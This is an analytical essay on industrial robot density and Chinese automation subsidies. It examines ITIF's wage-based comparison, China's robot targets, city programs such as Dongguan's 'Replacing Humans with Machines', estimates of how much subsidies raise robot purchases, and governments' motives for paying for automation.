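The correction also removes China from first place in ITIF's 2021 comparison, which it had led by a wide margin. If every ratio uses the corrected world average, South Korea has 3.9 times as many robots as expected, Taiwan 2.6, Singapore 2.3 and China 2.0. The United States falls from 70% of its expected number to 57%.

South Korea's lead is therefore harder to explain by wages than China's. Its robot density was 1,066 in 2025, seven times the world average. The International Federation of Robotics attributes this to the country's electronics and car industries. It attributes Singapore's density of 873 to the small number of factory workers there, which means a modest number of robots produces a high density.

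In 2017, Thailand's ratio of actual to expected robot density was 2.6, almost the same as China's, though Thailand had far fewer robots. It had 48 robots per 10,000 workers, and the formula predicted 19. A few large car plants could account for the difference of 29. Percentages make such gaps look large in low-wage countries, where the expected density is low.

Mexico's factory wages are similar to China's or lower. It had 16% more robots than expected in 2017, and in 2025 its robot density was 64, a third of China's, even though its large car industry should raise that figure. This simple comparison is better evidence than ITIF's formula that something other than wages has raised robot use in China. The gap is also growing, as robot installations in Mexico fell 7% in 2025, their third yearly decline, while China's rose 20%.

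In 2017, India was 66% below its expected robot density and Brazil was 83% below, so cheap labor does not by itself lead to excess automation. The International Federation of Robotics reports that India's installations grew 27% a year between 2020 and 2025, to almost 10,500. Brazil's rose 38% in 2025, to almost 4,300, because its car industry bought about three times as many robots as the year before. The federation thinks investment by Chinese carmakers was the most likely reason. A manufacturer that builds a plant abroad may bring much of the design with it, and then local wages have less influence on how many robots the plant uses.

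### What the gap shows about policy

In 2018, ITIF wrote that it was "not clear why some economies" were ahead and listed several possible reasons, including national robot strategies, tax breaks for equipment, public programs that help small manufacturers adopt technology, and favorable attitudes toward robots. By its 2021 estimate, ITIF attributed China's lead to "not market forces, but government policy", and it used the figure to ask Congress for a 10% tax credit for manufacturers' investment. The method still could not support this stronger claim, because it measures how much robot use wages don't explain, and policy is only one possible explanation for the rest.

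Industry mix is another possible explanation. ITIF ruled it out because many countries with low ratios, including Germany, France and the United States, have large car industries, while China's was relatively small for its economy. That argument leaves out electronics, which South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and China all produce in large quantities. According to Xinhua, electrical and electronics plants in China installed 96,400 robots in 2025, more than carmakers did. China's car industry has also become the world's largest, and ITIF later acknowledged that this had helped robot adoption. A fair test would compare robot densities industry by industry, at the same wages.

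The remaining gap also includes the effects of everything else that influences a firm's decision to automate, such as interest rates and staff turnover. Fake purchases that firms reported to collect subsidies could add to the gap, though ITIF doubts that they explain most of it. The federation gets its counts mainly from robot suppliers and national trade associations, so a buyer's false claim would not directly affect the counts.

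The pattern across countries fits the policy explanation only loosely. ITIF considered China's subsidies unmatched, yet in 2017 Thailand exceeded the level its wages would predict by just as much as China did, and South Korea exceeded it by more. Subsidy totals are also too uncertain to compare with the excess. Guangdong province reportedly planned to spend 943 billion yuan, about $135 billion, on replacing workers with machines, while the Boston Consulting Group put Chinese subsidies at about $6 billion. At $250,000 a system, $6 billion would cover 20% of the price of 120,000 systems, and Chinese firms installed fewer robots than that in 2016. The Guangdong figure probably includes private investment and ordinary factory equipment.

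The formula can also miss the effect of policy altogether. The world average already includes robots that governments in China, South Korea, Singapore and elsewhere helped to pay for, so it is not the level that firms would choose without state support. If every government subsidized robots equally, every country could match its expected density even though all of them had more robots than their firms would otherwise buy. China also has so many robots that it raises the world average it is compared with. The rest of the world had about 114 robots per 10,000 workers in 2024, compared with China's 166.

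Researchers need data on individual firms in cities with different subsidies to tell which robots firms bought because of the subsidies and which they would have bought anyway.

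## Targets and subsidies, and what they cause

China's ministries set targets for robot use, and city governments provide most of the subsidies meant to meet them. Cities began paying in different years and at different rates, and economists have used those differences to estimate the subsidies' effects. Their estimates, combined with figures on how many buyers received a payment, suggest that purchase subsidies account for perhaps a tenth of the robots Chinese firms buy, and probably no more than a quarter.

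### Three national targets

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set the first target in *工业和信息化部关于推进工业机器人产业发展的指导意见* (2015), a reprint of guidance it issued in 2013. It wanted more than 100 robots per 10,000 workers by 2020, along with three to five internationally competitive robot makers and more than 45% of the market for high-end robots. In the same document, it worried that localities were starting to build duplicate robot industries, and they kept doing so. Cheng and colleagues counted 6,478 registered companies with "robotics" in their names at the end of 2015, up from 221 in 2005, and the number had doubled each year since 2013.

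The goal for 2020 later rose to 150 robots per 10,000 workers, although sources disagree about it. IFR's *China Seeking to Join the Top 10 Robotics Nations by 2020* (2016) reports that Wang Ruixiang, president of the China Machinery Industry Federation, announced the figure at a meeting in Shanghai. Cheng and colleagues trace it to Made in China 2025, the State Council's manufacturing strategy of 2015. Ma gives the strategy's goal as 100 robots per 100,000 workers, which must be a mistake, because that equals 10 per 10,000 and China already had 49 per 10,000 in 2015. Most likely, the goal set in 2013 was 100 per 10,000 and 150 replaced it.

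The third target is in the robot industry's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, *“十四五”机器人产业发展规划*. The plan puts China's robot density in 2020 at 246 and aims to double it by 2025. The ministry and 16 other departments repeated that aim in a January 2023 action plan, according to Xinhua's *China to boost density of manufacturing robots* (2023). Ma and Shen report the goal as 500 in *China’s Leap into Robotics for Industry*, but that number is not in the plan and comes from doubling 246 to 492 and rounding up.

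### What the targets required

The International Federation of Robotics' revised figures imply that China's robot density in 2020 was about 78, so China missed both goals for that year. The federation's earlier figures, which Chinese officials also used, left out most Chinese factory workers. On those figures, China met every target early.

| Target | Deadline | Year China reached it, old count | Year China reached it, all factory workers |
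|---|---|---|---|
| 100 robots per 10,000 workers | 2020 | 2018 | 2022 |
| 150 robots per 10,000 workers | 2020 | 2019 | 2024 |
| Twice the density of 2020 | 2025 | 2024 | 2024 |

The old workforce count made the targets much easier to meet. Ma's table of the federation's data shows 943,000 robots in China in 2020 and a density of 246 per 10,000 workers, which implies a workforce of about 38 million. With that workforce, a density of 150 requires 575,000 robots. PACE Today's *China aims to top global workforce automation rankings* reported the target next to a manufacturing workforce of about 100 million, which would require 1.5 million robots, a number China did not reach until about 2022.

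The same calculation gives a counted workforce of about 52 million for 2015, so the count fell by more than a quarter in five years, while total manufacturing employment stayed a little above 100 million. The count probably fell because jobs moved to private companies, which it left out. This drop made robot density grow fivefold between 2015 and 2020, although the number of robots grew only 3.7-fold. If the counted workforce had stayed the same size, density would have reached about 180 in 2020, not 246.

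The starting point was uncertain too. The federation's July 2016 release put China's 2015 robot density at 36, but its later *China aims for global leadership in robotics* put it at 49. Reaching the goal of 150 meant roughly quadrupling density from 36 or tripling it from 49.

Doubling robot density is a more reliable goal, because a count that always misses the same share of workers still gives the right growth rate. The old count implied roughly 36 million to 38 million workers throughout the early 2020s, so China's density more than doubled by either method.

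If officials had pushed firms to buy robots in time for the 2020 deadline, installations should have bunched up just before it. In Ma's table, they fell 9% in 2019, rose 20% in 2020 and rose 59% in 2021, the year after the deadline. This is a weak test, because China had already reached the target of 150 on paper in 2019 and officials had no reason to hurry. But it does not support the idea that the target itself drove purchases.

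China clearly missed one other goal for 2020, to supply 100,000 industrial robots a year with Chinese technology. Shen counts it as met because the country produced 237,000 robots that year, but that total includes the output of foreign companies' Chinese plants. According to IFR, foreign makers had 73% of the Chinese market in 2020, which leaves about 45,000 robots for Chinese makers. Chinese makers passed 100,000 in 2022, when their share of installations was 36%.

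### From plan to purchase

The ministry's 2013 guidance ends by telling localities to draw up their own measures. Luo, Chu and Liu (2019), in *机器人的发展*, judged that China supported the use and study of robots more strongly than the other countries they compared it with. To find the local programs, Ma searched a Peking University database of laws and regulations for documents that mentioned robots or automation, set out a usable payment scheme and called the payment a subsidy. The search found 244 city policies issued between 2014 and 2023. The number of cities with a program rose from two in 2014 to 93 in 2023, about a third of all Chinese cities.

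These programs pay between 5% and 30% of the cost of buying or leasing a robot. The average is 17.5%, or $7,000 on a $40,000 robot. About 85% of the policies are open to firms of any size, 7.5% require an investment of more than $15 million, and 6.3% are only for firms that the local government has picked.

Cities with more tax revenue, more large factories and more foreign investment were more likely to start paying subsidies. Local wages made no detectable difference. Subsidies also went to places where firms were already buying robots, such as Huizhou, an electronics center in Guangdong. More than 20% of the firms that Cheng and colleagues surveyed there used robots in 2015. In April 2026, one of the city's districts announced new grants for the robot industry that run to the end of 2027, according to Global Trade Alert's *State aid to support development of artificial intelligence and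 robotics industry*.

The best-documented program is in Dongguan, a factory city in Guangdong that began its "Replacing Humans with Machines" policy in 2014. Firms that invested in new equipment could apply to the city for partial reimbursement from a fund of 200 million yuan a year. 1,262 firms had applied by the end of 2015. They had invested more than 10 billion yuan and cut 71,000 jobs, according to a *People's Daily* article that Cheng and colleagues quote.

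If Dongguan spent the whole fund in both years, it paid less than 4% of the cost, or 400 million yuan out of more than 10 billion. The subsidy rate in a policy document can therefore be much higher than the share a city ends up paying.

They also imply that the investments were already close to profitable. Firms spent about 141,000 yuan for each job they cut. Huang's *Replacing Humans with Machines* gives average local pay in 2015 as 3,489 yuan a month, or about 42,000 a year, so the machines paid for themselves in about 3.4 years. A 4% subsidy shortens that by seven weeks. Both totals come from city officials, who had reasons to make the program look good, and a firm's labor costs are higher than the wages it pays. Still, if the figures are roughly right, the purchase was worthwhile for most of these firms without the city's money.

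**Local robots.** About 43% of the policies in Ma's data pay only for robots made locally, and another 28% pay more for them. Such rules benefit a mayor because the subsidy helps both the factory that buys the robot and the one that makes it. In 2013, the ministry encouraged a national version of this by proposing a catalog of recommended products and urging users to choose Chinese brands. The 2021 plan banned discriminatory clauses in tenders, which suggests the ministry had come to see local favoritism as a problem.

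The preference for local robots probably weakens the subsidies' effect on automation. Foreign makers supplied nearly three-quarters of China's robots in 2020. Some have plants in China, but few cities have one, so a local-only subsidy often excludes the robot a factory would otherwise choose. The firm then has to choose between a subsidized robot that suits it less and an unsubsidized one that suits it better.

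**Taxes and loans.** The state also supports robot makers in ways that a search for subsidy policies will miss. The 2021 plan offers them government purchases, help in raising money from banks and investment funds, and extra tax deductions for research. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration* (2026), Unitree, a maker of humanoid robots, received 76 million yuan in tax relief in the first nine months of 2025, more than twice the 32 million yuan it received in direct grants.

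Cheap credit can also be worth as much to a buyer as a subsidy. Suppose a factory would normally borrow at 8%, and a state bank lends it the full price of a system for ten years at 5%. The saving on repayments is worth about 13% of the price, compared with an average subsidy of 17.5%.

**Officials and inflated claims.** City leaders in China are promoted by the level of government above them, so they gain from showing progress on national priorities. The easiest way to show progress is to count projects, machines or jobs replaced, and Dongguan reported all three. By early 2017, its officials had counted 2,698 projects and about 200,000 redundant workers, according to Huang. An official there explained why the city paid firms but not the displaced workers: "I haven't heard any case of a petition due to replacement by machines."

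Firms also have reasons to exaggerate. When a city pays a share of the price, the buyer and seller can both gain by inflating the invoice. If they invoice a $250,000 system at $300,000, a 20% subsidy gives them an extra $10,000 to divide. A city official would find this hard to detect because each system is built for one factory and has no list price. Li and Chen (2016), in *Chinese robotics makers feast on government subsidies*, reported that badly designed programs were leading to abuse and waste, as they had in electric vehicles and renewable energy. They found that local subsidies had raised some robot companies' profits by as much as 60% in the first half of 2016. Cheng and colleagues cite a report that subsidies made up 40% of net profits at four listed robot makers that year.

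### How much money is involved

Cheng and colleagues describe Guangdong's planned 943 billion yuan (about $135 billion), the largest sum in discussions of Chinese robot policy, as a government fund, but it cannot be a robot subsidy. Shen gives the average price of an industrial robot sold in China in 2016 as 300,000 yuan. At that price, the money would buy 3.1 million robots, while the whole world had about 1.8 million that year.

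The number of robots sold puts a rough upper limit on purchase subsidies. Chinese firms installed about 1.4 million robots between 2014 and 2022. If buyers had received the average payment of $7,000 for every robot, the total would be $9.8 billion. If the subsidies had also covered installation and programming, which can triple the price, the total would be about $29 billion, still far less than the Guangdong figure. Many buyers received nothing, so the Boston Consulting Group's estimate of about $6 billion is plausible and may be high. Li and Chen's figure for local support to the robot industry in the first half of 2016 is only "hundreds of millions of yuan", which is less than $150 million.

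Made in China 2025 may have moved existing subsidies around without adding to them. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, compared listed companies that the strategy favored with similar companies that it did not. According to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, the favored companies received somewhat more money labeled as support for innovation but not more subsidies in total, and their productivity barely changed.

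### Who bought robots in 2015

The most direct evidence on who received subsidies is a survey by Cheng and colleagues, whose interviewers visited factories in Guangdong and Hubei provinces in 2016 and asked about 2015. Of 1,115 firms, 8.6% (about 96) used robots. Only 15% of those (about 14) had received a subsidy specifically for robots.

That share was probably above the national average for 2015, because few cities outside Guangdong had a program yet. It has probably risen since, as programs spread. The question also did not cover cheap loans, tax relief and grants for equipment in general.

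State-owned firms were 4.2 percentage points less likely to use robots than private firms, after allowing for size, industry, province and capital per worker, though the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. If state pressure were the main reason for adoption, one would expect state-owned firms to use more robots than similar private firms. Cheng and colleagues suggest that state-owned firms respond less to market forces.

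However, firms whose chief executive belonged to the Communist Party were 4.8 percentage points more likely to use robots, after also controlling for wages, turnover and other firm traits. These firms did not spend more on ordinary machinery. Their executives may have had better access to subsidies, or have wanted to be seen supporting a national priority. In either case, policy would have encouraged robot use in a way that does not show up as a robot subsidy.

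Labor costs were also associated with robot use. Firms with wages one standard deviation above the average were 3.1 percentage points more likely to use robots, and firms with high voluntary turnover were 2.7 points more likely. These are large differences, since only 8.6% of firms had any robots. Because the survey covers a single year, it cannot show that high wages came first. Firms with robots may pay more because they employ technicians.

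Cheng and colleagues found that robot use was associated with workers quitting but not with firms dismissing them, and concluded that robots had displaced few people. Huang's interviews in Dongguan suggest another explanation. Overtime made up about two-thirds of a worker's pay there, so an employer could cut overtime, wait for people to resign and avoid severance pay. These departures would look voluntary in a survey.

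### Cities before and after a subsidy

Ma used the spread of the programs as a natural experiment, comparing 63 cities that introduced a subsidy by 2020 with 219 that did not. The cities with a subsidy started out with about seven times as many robot patent applications on average and nearly four times as many new manufacturing firms.

Simply comparing subsidized and unsubsidized cities would therefore be misleading. The paper instead uses synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to the unsubsidized cities whose earlier trends resemble those of the subsidized ones. It uses this weighted group to estimate what would have happened without the subsidy, and the estimated effect is the gap that opens between the two groups after the subsidy starts.

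| Outcome after a city introduces a subsidy | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Robot patent applications | +13.6% |
| New companies that make robots | +29.5% |
| New manufacturing firms | −14.0% |
| New carmaking firms | −28.3% |
| New electronics firms | −36.7% |
| Revenue of large industrial firms | +7.8% |
| Employment at large industrial firms | +5.8% |

Patents of all kinds rose by 3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the effect was specific to robots. Ma reads the estimates directly as percentages, which exaggerates the larger declines. The reported fall of 36.7%, for example, should be about 31%.

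Ma argues that large firms with good access to credit gained most from the subsidy, cut their costs and left less room for newcomers. This fits the larger declines in cars and electronics, which use the most robots. But new factories may instead have been opening inland because wages and rents were rising fastest in the rich coastal cities that adopted subsidies early. The method accounts for this only to the extent that its weighted comparison cities faced the same increases in wages and rents.

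The larger gap in the evidence is that Ma has no city-level data on how many robots firms used. Ma infers that use rose from growth in local robot makers and patents, since most programs favor local robots. But cities that pay robot buyers often support robot makers as well. Dongguan, for example, has an industrial zone where public incubators help hundreds of robotics firms. Such aid could produce more patents and companies even if factories bought no extra robots.

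Su raised doubts about the design when discussing a 2025 version of the paper, which Ma wrote with Yuxiao Hu and which reports the same pattern. In the charts, the gap between cities that adopted subsidies early and those that adopted them late was already growing before 2014, when the first subsidies began. The estimated effect of the subsidies may therefore include growth that was already under way. Su also pointed out that the paper shows large firms gaining, but not that easier borrowing caused their gains.

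### How strongly firms respond to price

Hong Cheng also worked with Drozd and colleagues on *The Future of Labor* (2021), which measured how firms react when subsidies make machines cheaper. It used a 2018 survey of 1,618 Chinese manufacturers that recorded their purchases of robots and computer-controlled machine tools between 2015 and 2017, along with the subsidies they received.

The team used differences in subsidy rates between cities and industries instead of comparing subsidized firms with unsubsidized ones. A firm with booming sales may both buy machines and apply for subsidies, so that comparison would not isolate the effect of the subsidy. A firm cannot choose the subsidy rates, so the rates affect the price it pays for machines but do not depend on its sales. This is true only if cities did not set high rates for industries that were about to automate anyway.

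The estimated elasticity of substitution is 3.8, ranging from 3 to 4.5 depending on the specification. The paper gives the example of nailing two pieces of material together, which either a worker with a hammer or a robot can do. The elasticity measures how much a firm shifts from the worker to the robot when the robot becomes cheaper. A value of 3.8 means that if the price of automation falls by 1% relative to the cost of workers and their tools, firms use about 3.8% more automation per unit of labor.

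The effect compounds for larger price cuts. A 17.5% subsidy roughly doubles the ratio of automation to labor. A firm that had split its production budget evenly between automated machines and workers with tools would spend about 63% of it on machines after the subsidy. If the elasticity were 1, the split would stay even, because the firm would buy just enough extra machines to offset the lower price.

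The estimate fits the evidence on wages. A 10% wage increase makes robots about 9% cheaper relative to labor, which implies 44% more automation per worker at an elasticity of 3.8. The jump in adoption that followed minimum wage increases in Chinese border cities is a different quantity, but both suggest that firms react strongly to relative costs.

The elasticity applies to firms that were already automating, so it does not show how many firms buy their first robot because of a subsidy. That matters a great deal where more than nine in ten firms have no robots. The elasticity covers machine tools as well as robots, and it describes a ratio, which can rise because a firm buys more machines or employs fewer people.

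### When subsidies do not replace workers

The stated purpose of the Chinese programs was to replace workers. A European program paid for similar machines without that purpose, and its effects were different. In *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants*, Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2025) studied European Union grants to small and medium-sized manufacturers in Finland between 1994 and 2018. The grants averaged 80,000 euros and paid for new machinery, including robots and computer-controlled tools.

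The researchers compared firms that won a grant with firms that applied and lost. They used machine learning to read the officials' evaluation reports and match winners to losers with similar assessments. Winning a grant raised employment by 23% but did not change the share of educated workers, labor's share of income, or productivity.

In 74% of grant applications, the firm wanted to expand, for example by launching new products, and only 14% mentioned workforce reasons. A piston maker that the researchers visited had bought a robotic arm and a machine tool because its old equipment could not make the new pistons. Hirvonen and colleagues conclude that the grants mostly paid for modest additions to firms that were already growing.

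They caution against applying the results elsewhere, and the setting differs from China's. The Finnish firms made specialized goods in small batches, where a new machine tends to add products, whereas in a plant that makes the same part millions of times it tends to replace workers. Huang found that automation in four Dongguan factories cut the number of workers on a production line by 67% to 85%.

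Even in Guangdong, job losses were much smaller across whole firms than on single production lines. Huang cites a study of 299 manufacturers there that upgraded their technology and shed an average of 96 workers each, or 9.6% of their workforce. Dongguan's deputy mayor claimed that more than three-quarters of firms in the city's program had kept or increased their total staff. Ma also estimates that large firms added 5.8% more workers, but those firms may have taken the jobs from smaller competitors and from companies that never opened. The Finnish comparison cannot rule this out either, because it measures only the winners' growth.

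### How much of China's robot use subsidies explain

The share of China's robots that exist because of purchase subsidies depends on how many robots were subsidized and how many of those would not have been bought otherwise.

In 2015, about 15% of the robot-using firms in the survey had a subsidy. The share of robots subsidized today is unknown, but half is a generous guess. About a third of cities had a subsidy program by 2023. These are the more industrial cities, but many of their programs pay only for locally made robots.

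As for buyers' responses, Ma's model of Chinese industry, in which a 20% subsidy raises output but lowers productivity, also has that subsidy increasing demand for robots by 65%. This means that 65 of every 165 subsidized robots, or 39%, are extra. The elasticity of 3.8 gives a higher proportion, 52%, at the average rate of 17.5%. At the 4% that Dongguan seems to have paid, it gives only 14%. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all robots that the subsidies caused:

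| Response of buyers | 15% of robots subsidized | 50% subsidized | All subsidized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma's model, 20% subsidy | 6% | 20% | 39% |
| Elasticity of 3.8, 17.5% subsidy | 8% | 26% | 52% |
| Elasticity of 3.8, 4% subsidy | 2% | 7% | 14% |

The realistic results are in the first two columns and range from 2% to 26%. The higher ones are probably overestimates, because they are calculated as if the whole rise in automation per worker came from new machines. About 10% is a reasonable central guess.

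This is too little to explain the whole gap between China's robot use and the level its wages predict. In the corrected data for 2021, China had about twice as many robots as predicted. Purchase subsidies alone could explain a doubling only if every robot had received the average rate and firms had responded as strongly as the elasticity of 3.8 implies.

Other state support probably adds to the total, but nobody has measured by how much. It includes cheap loans to buyers, pressure on firms with political ties, and the policies that built up China's electric vehicle industry, which buys many robots. Aid to robot makers may matter most, because it can lower the price for every buyer, including those in cities with no program. The average price of a robot sold in China fell 37% between 2016 and 2023, from 300,000 yuan to 188,000, a drop about twice the size of the average subsidy. Larger production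 runs and a shift toward simpler models would have caused some of that drop without government help.

The average subsidy makes a robot cheaper relative to a worker by as much as two years of wage growth did from 2005 to 2016, when real manufacturing wages rose 9.7% a year. Where wages were rising that fast, a typical subsidy mostly led firms to buy robots about two years earlier than they otherwise would have. None of these studies follows a city after its subsidy ends, so they don't show whether purchases then drop below their earlier level, as they should if firms had only bought sooner.

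## Why a state pays for automation that firms would not choose

About a third of Chinese cities subsidize robot purchases, though these subsidies probably account for only about a tenth of the robots that Chinese firms buy. The usual economic case for a subsidy is that people other than the buyer also benefit. ITIF's *I Haven’t Worked in Industry, But I’m Right About America’s Robot Problem* makes this case for robots and puts the firm's share of society's total return on new equipment at about half. But the same argument applies to a printing press, and it gives no reason to prefer robots from a particular country or city. Chinese governments have other reasons that are specific to robots.

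### Fewer workers and higher wages

Chinese officials usually present robots as an answer to labor problems, according to Cheng and colleagues. The workforce will shrink for decades, and factories need years to train technicians and find suppliers. Firms tend to start automating too late because the technicians they train may leave for competitors. Paying firms to start early should therefore make the shift to automation less disruptive.

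The main objection is that if workers become scarce, their pay will rise and firms will find robots profitable without a subsidy. Robots also wear out. If they last ten years, those installed in 2025 will be scrap by 2035, while the United Nations projects 120 million fewer Chinese workers in 2040. Technicians' skills last longer than the machines, so the argument for preparing early supports paying for training at least as strongly as paying for robots.

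Recent data don't show a general labor shortage either. Shen cites a government forecast that manufacturing would be short of nearly 30 million people in 2025, but no shortage on that scale occurred. If each robot system replaced 3.6 workers, as ITIF assumed, filling that gap would have taken 8.3 million systems, about four times as many robots as China had. In EUCLERA's English translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, which China adopted in March 2026, the government acknowledges "considerable pressure weighing on employment and personal income growth". The plan's main indicators include a ceiling on unemployment but no target for robots. Some occupations do have shortages, though. Of 100 occupations that the labor ministry listed as short of workers in 2023, 41 were in manufacturing.

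A related motive is to keep factories in China as wages rise, even if they employ fewer people. The State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015) warned of a "two-way squeeze" from rich countries rebuilding their industry and poorer ones taking over cheap production. When a plant moves abroad, its suppliers may follow, taking skills that are hard to rebuild. Robots could prevent this by making it cheaper to stay. The 2026 plan promises that manufacturing's share of the economy will be "kept at an appropriate level".

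Robots only partly offset a wage gap. Suppose a plant could pay workers $15,000 a year in China or $5,000 abroad. The work of 3.6 people then costs $54,000 a year in China and $18,000 abroad. A $250,000 robot system that does this work for ten years costs about $37,300 a year at 8% interest, which cuts the gap from $36,000 to $19,300. A 20% subsidy cuts it to $11,800. To close the gap, the system would have to cost about half its full price. Until then, nearby suppliers, better infrastructure or higher quality must make up the difference, as they often do in China.

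Even if a government succeeds in maintaining manufacturing's share of the economy, it has to find buyers for the extra goods, because people in richer countries spend more of their income on services. China's planners admit to an "acute" mismatch between strong supply and weak demand at home, and more automation would add to the supply.

### A domestic robot industry

Governments may also subsidize robot buyers to help robot makers. The argument assumes that makers' costs fall as they gain production experience. Suppose a maker's unit costs fall by 15% each time its cumulative output doubles. A Chinese maker whose costs are 25% higher than a Japanese rival's would catch up after its cumulative output had grown 2.6-fold, if the rival's costs stayed the same. Subsidies could bring in the early orders it needs.

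The prospect of catching up is not enough to justify public money, because a maker that expects to catch up could borrow to cover its early losses. The state has a role if banks wrongly refuse to lend, or if the maker's experience also helps other firms, such as parts suppliers. Both are plausible for a new industry. But it is hard for a government to judge which makers will catch up, and to stop paying those that don't.

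City subsidies also slow learning when each city favors its own makers. If ten makers split a market equally and learn nothing from one another, each has a tenth of a single maker's experience. With the same 15% learning rate, their costs would be about 70% higher.

Chinese robot makers have nevertheless gained a lot of market share at home. Grant-Chapman and colleagues report that they supply all the robots that China's textile and clothing industry buys, 80% in food and beverages and 59% in electronics, but only 31% in cars, where Japanese and European makers have long been established. They argue that exports would be better evidence of competitiveness, because Chinese makers compete on more equal terms abroad.

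States also pay for automation to depend less on foreign suppliers. In 2015, the State Council described China's high-end equipment as "highly dependent on foreign countries". The CPC Central Committee and State Council's *Outline of the National Innovation-Driven Development Strategy* (2016) says that "critical core technologies are controlled by others". If a foreign government cut off robots or parts during a dispute, Chinese factories could not easily replace them, and developing substitutes takes years. A single firm has little reason to pay more for a Chinese robot to guard against this, because the danger is to the whole country. Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) says that foreign sanctions strengthened Beijing's determination to become self-sufficient.

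However, subsidizing robot use can increase dependence on foreign suppliers at first. China imported 71% of its new robots in 2019. Robots from Chinese makers may also contain foreign servo motors, which move the arm, and foreign controllers, which direct it. Shen judged in 2024 that China still lagged in both. An embargo would take time to do damage, because robots already in factories would keep working until they needed parts that China could not make.

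### War and national standing

Industrial robots could have military value even in civilian plants. A long war would use up weapons faster than arms makers could replace them, and civilian factories could help if they switched quickly to making weapons. Robots can be easier to adapt to a new product than machines built for one job, but private firms earn nothing from being ready to make weapons that may never be needed. The state may therefore pay for that readiness.

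Chinese leaders connect manufacturing with defense. The 2016 strategy calls for "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between the armed forces and civilian industry. The 2026 plan promises a "strategic hinterland and back-up capacity for key industries", meaning reserve production, much of it inland. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026) links that plan to the military's growing use of AI. American officials have also connected the two. The U.S. government's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* called a strong domestic industry essential if the United States was to stay involved in developing the technology, which officials expected to become more important in weapons.

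A robot that welds car doors needs more than a new program to make shells. It also needs new grippers, fixtures, materials and inspection, and often different machines beside it. A government that wanted wartime capacity could pay selected plants to keep those things ready for much less than it would cost to subsidize robots for appliance makers.

National prestige is harder to separate from the economic arguments. According to the 2016 strategy, China stagnated in modern times partly because it had "let previous technological revolutions pass it by". Cheng and colleagues trace this view to the foreign invasions that followed the Opium War of the 1840s, which many Chinese people attribute to inferior technology. In 346 articles about industrial robots published between 2009 and 2019 in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, they found 206 uses of terms for an industrial, technological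 or robot revolution and 85 uses of terms for job replacement or unemployment.

This argument is weak where it assumes that a country with a technology will benefit from it. A country catches up by using machines productively, and a high robot count doesn't show that it does. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union had many robots but no matching gain in output.

### The city's own interest

City leaders who want promotion have their own reason to subsidize robots, because a robot maker brings investment, jobs and tax revenue to the city. If too many cities build robot industries, much of the resulting loss falls on other cities and on the banks, so a subsidy can make sense for a mayor even when it doesn't for the country. Cheng and colleagues also note that subsidies give officials and firms more chances to enrich themselves than spending on training would.

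Rivalry between cities lets them try different policies and may produce a few strong companies. But the central government now treats much of this competition as harmful. In its 2026 plan, it promises to build a unified national market and to tackle "vicious competition", partly by monitoring production capacity.

### Which motives are at work

Officials can give any of these reasons for the same program, and citing a labor shortage sounds better than saying they want to help a local company. The rules for who gets the money are better evidence of their motives, because different motives call for different rules.

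| If the main motive were | The money would go to | What Chinese governments do |
|---|---|---|
| A shortage of workers | Buyers of any robot, especially where wages are rising | Local wages made no detectable difference to which cities started paying |
| Independence from foreign suppliers | Buyers of any Chinese robot, and makers of scarce parts | Central plans favor Chinese brands and parts |
| The city's own growth | Buyers of robots made in that city | 43% of city programs pay only for local robots, and 28% pay more for them |

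Guangzhou subsidized only robots from Guangzhou, and Grant-Chapman and colleagues found a similar preference in Tianjin, which in 2018 began offering discounts to first-time buyers of local robots. Only a city's interest in its own industry explains this preference, since a Japanese robot helps a factory short of workers as much as a Chinese one does, and a country worried about an embargo is equally safe with robots from Guangzhou or Shenyang.

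Dongguan's "Replacing Humans with Machines" program is an exception, since it helped firms pay for new equipment in general. Another 29% of city programs show no preference for local makers. In these places, the labor argument may be the actual reason for the programs. Elsewhere, it may still have persuaded officials to create one, even if local industry shaped the terms.

Robot makers also seem to get more support than robot buyers. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the Chinese state committed more than $20 billion to robotics around the turn of 2025, including tax credits, grants, loans and public venture funds. If buyers had received the average payment of $7,000 for each of the 295,000 robots installed in 2024, purchase subsidies would have totaled about $2.1 billion. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the state may recover its loans and investments.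 Even so, a government mainly concerned with labor shortages would probably give buyers a larger share.

State purchases fit this pattern. China Mobile has little factory labor to replace, so its purchase of humanoid robots makes more sense as help for the robot makers. ITIF claims that officials also give companies "administrative guidance", which in effect orders them to install robots. The survey by Cheng and colleagues shows little sign of such orders in 2015, since state-owned firms were no more likely than private ones to use robots.

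### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India

Japan had an obvious labor motive, since its population was aging and its wages were high. In 1980, the robot industry used low-interest public finance to set up a leasing company that helped smaller firms get robots. But Japan's 2015 robot strategy also set sales goals. It aimed to double the market for factory robots to 1.2 trillion yen by 2020 and to expand the market outside factories twentyfold, to the same size. The second goal covered work such as nursing care, where staff were scarce. Japanese companies already led the world in industrial robots, so independence from foreign suppliers can't have been a major reason for the strategy.

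South Korea passed a law to promote intelligent robots in 2008, about a decade before its working-age population began to shrink. The law aimed to develop the robot industry as well as spread its products, which suggests that officials were thinking about future exports as much as labor shortages. Korean governments have not always pushed for more automation. In 2017, South Korea moved to reduce a tax break for automation equipment, which newspapers called the first robot tax.

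Singapore is the clearest case of a labor motive because its government chose to make labor scarcer. It limits how many foreign workers a firm may employ and charges firms a monthly levy for many of them. From 2010, it tightened these rules and gave firms large tax deductions for automation equipment, wherever it was made.

The levy affects a firm's calculation in the same way as a robot subsidy. If a worker earns $15,000 a year, a levy of $300 a month shortens the payback period of a $250,000 system from 4.6 years to 3.7, about as much as a 20% subsidy would. But robots bought because of the levy count as wage-justified automation, since the levy is part of current labor costs, while those bought because of the subsidy do not. A government can therefore cause a great deal of automation that this measure does not count as excessive.

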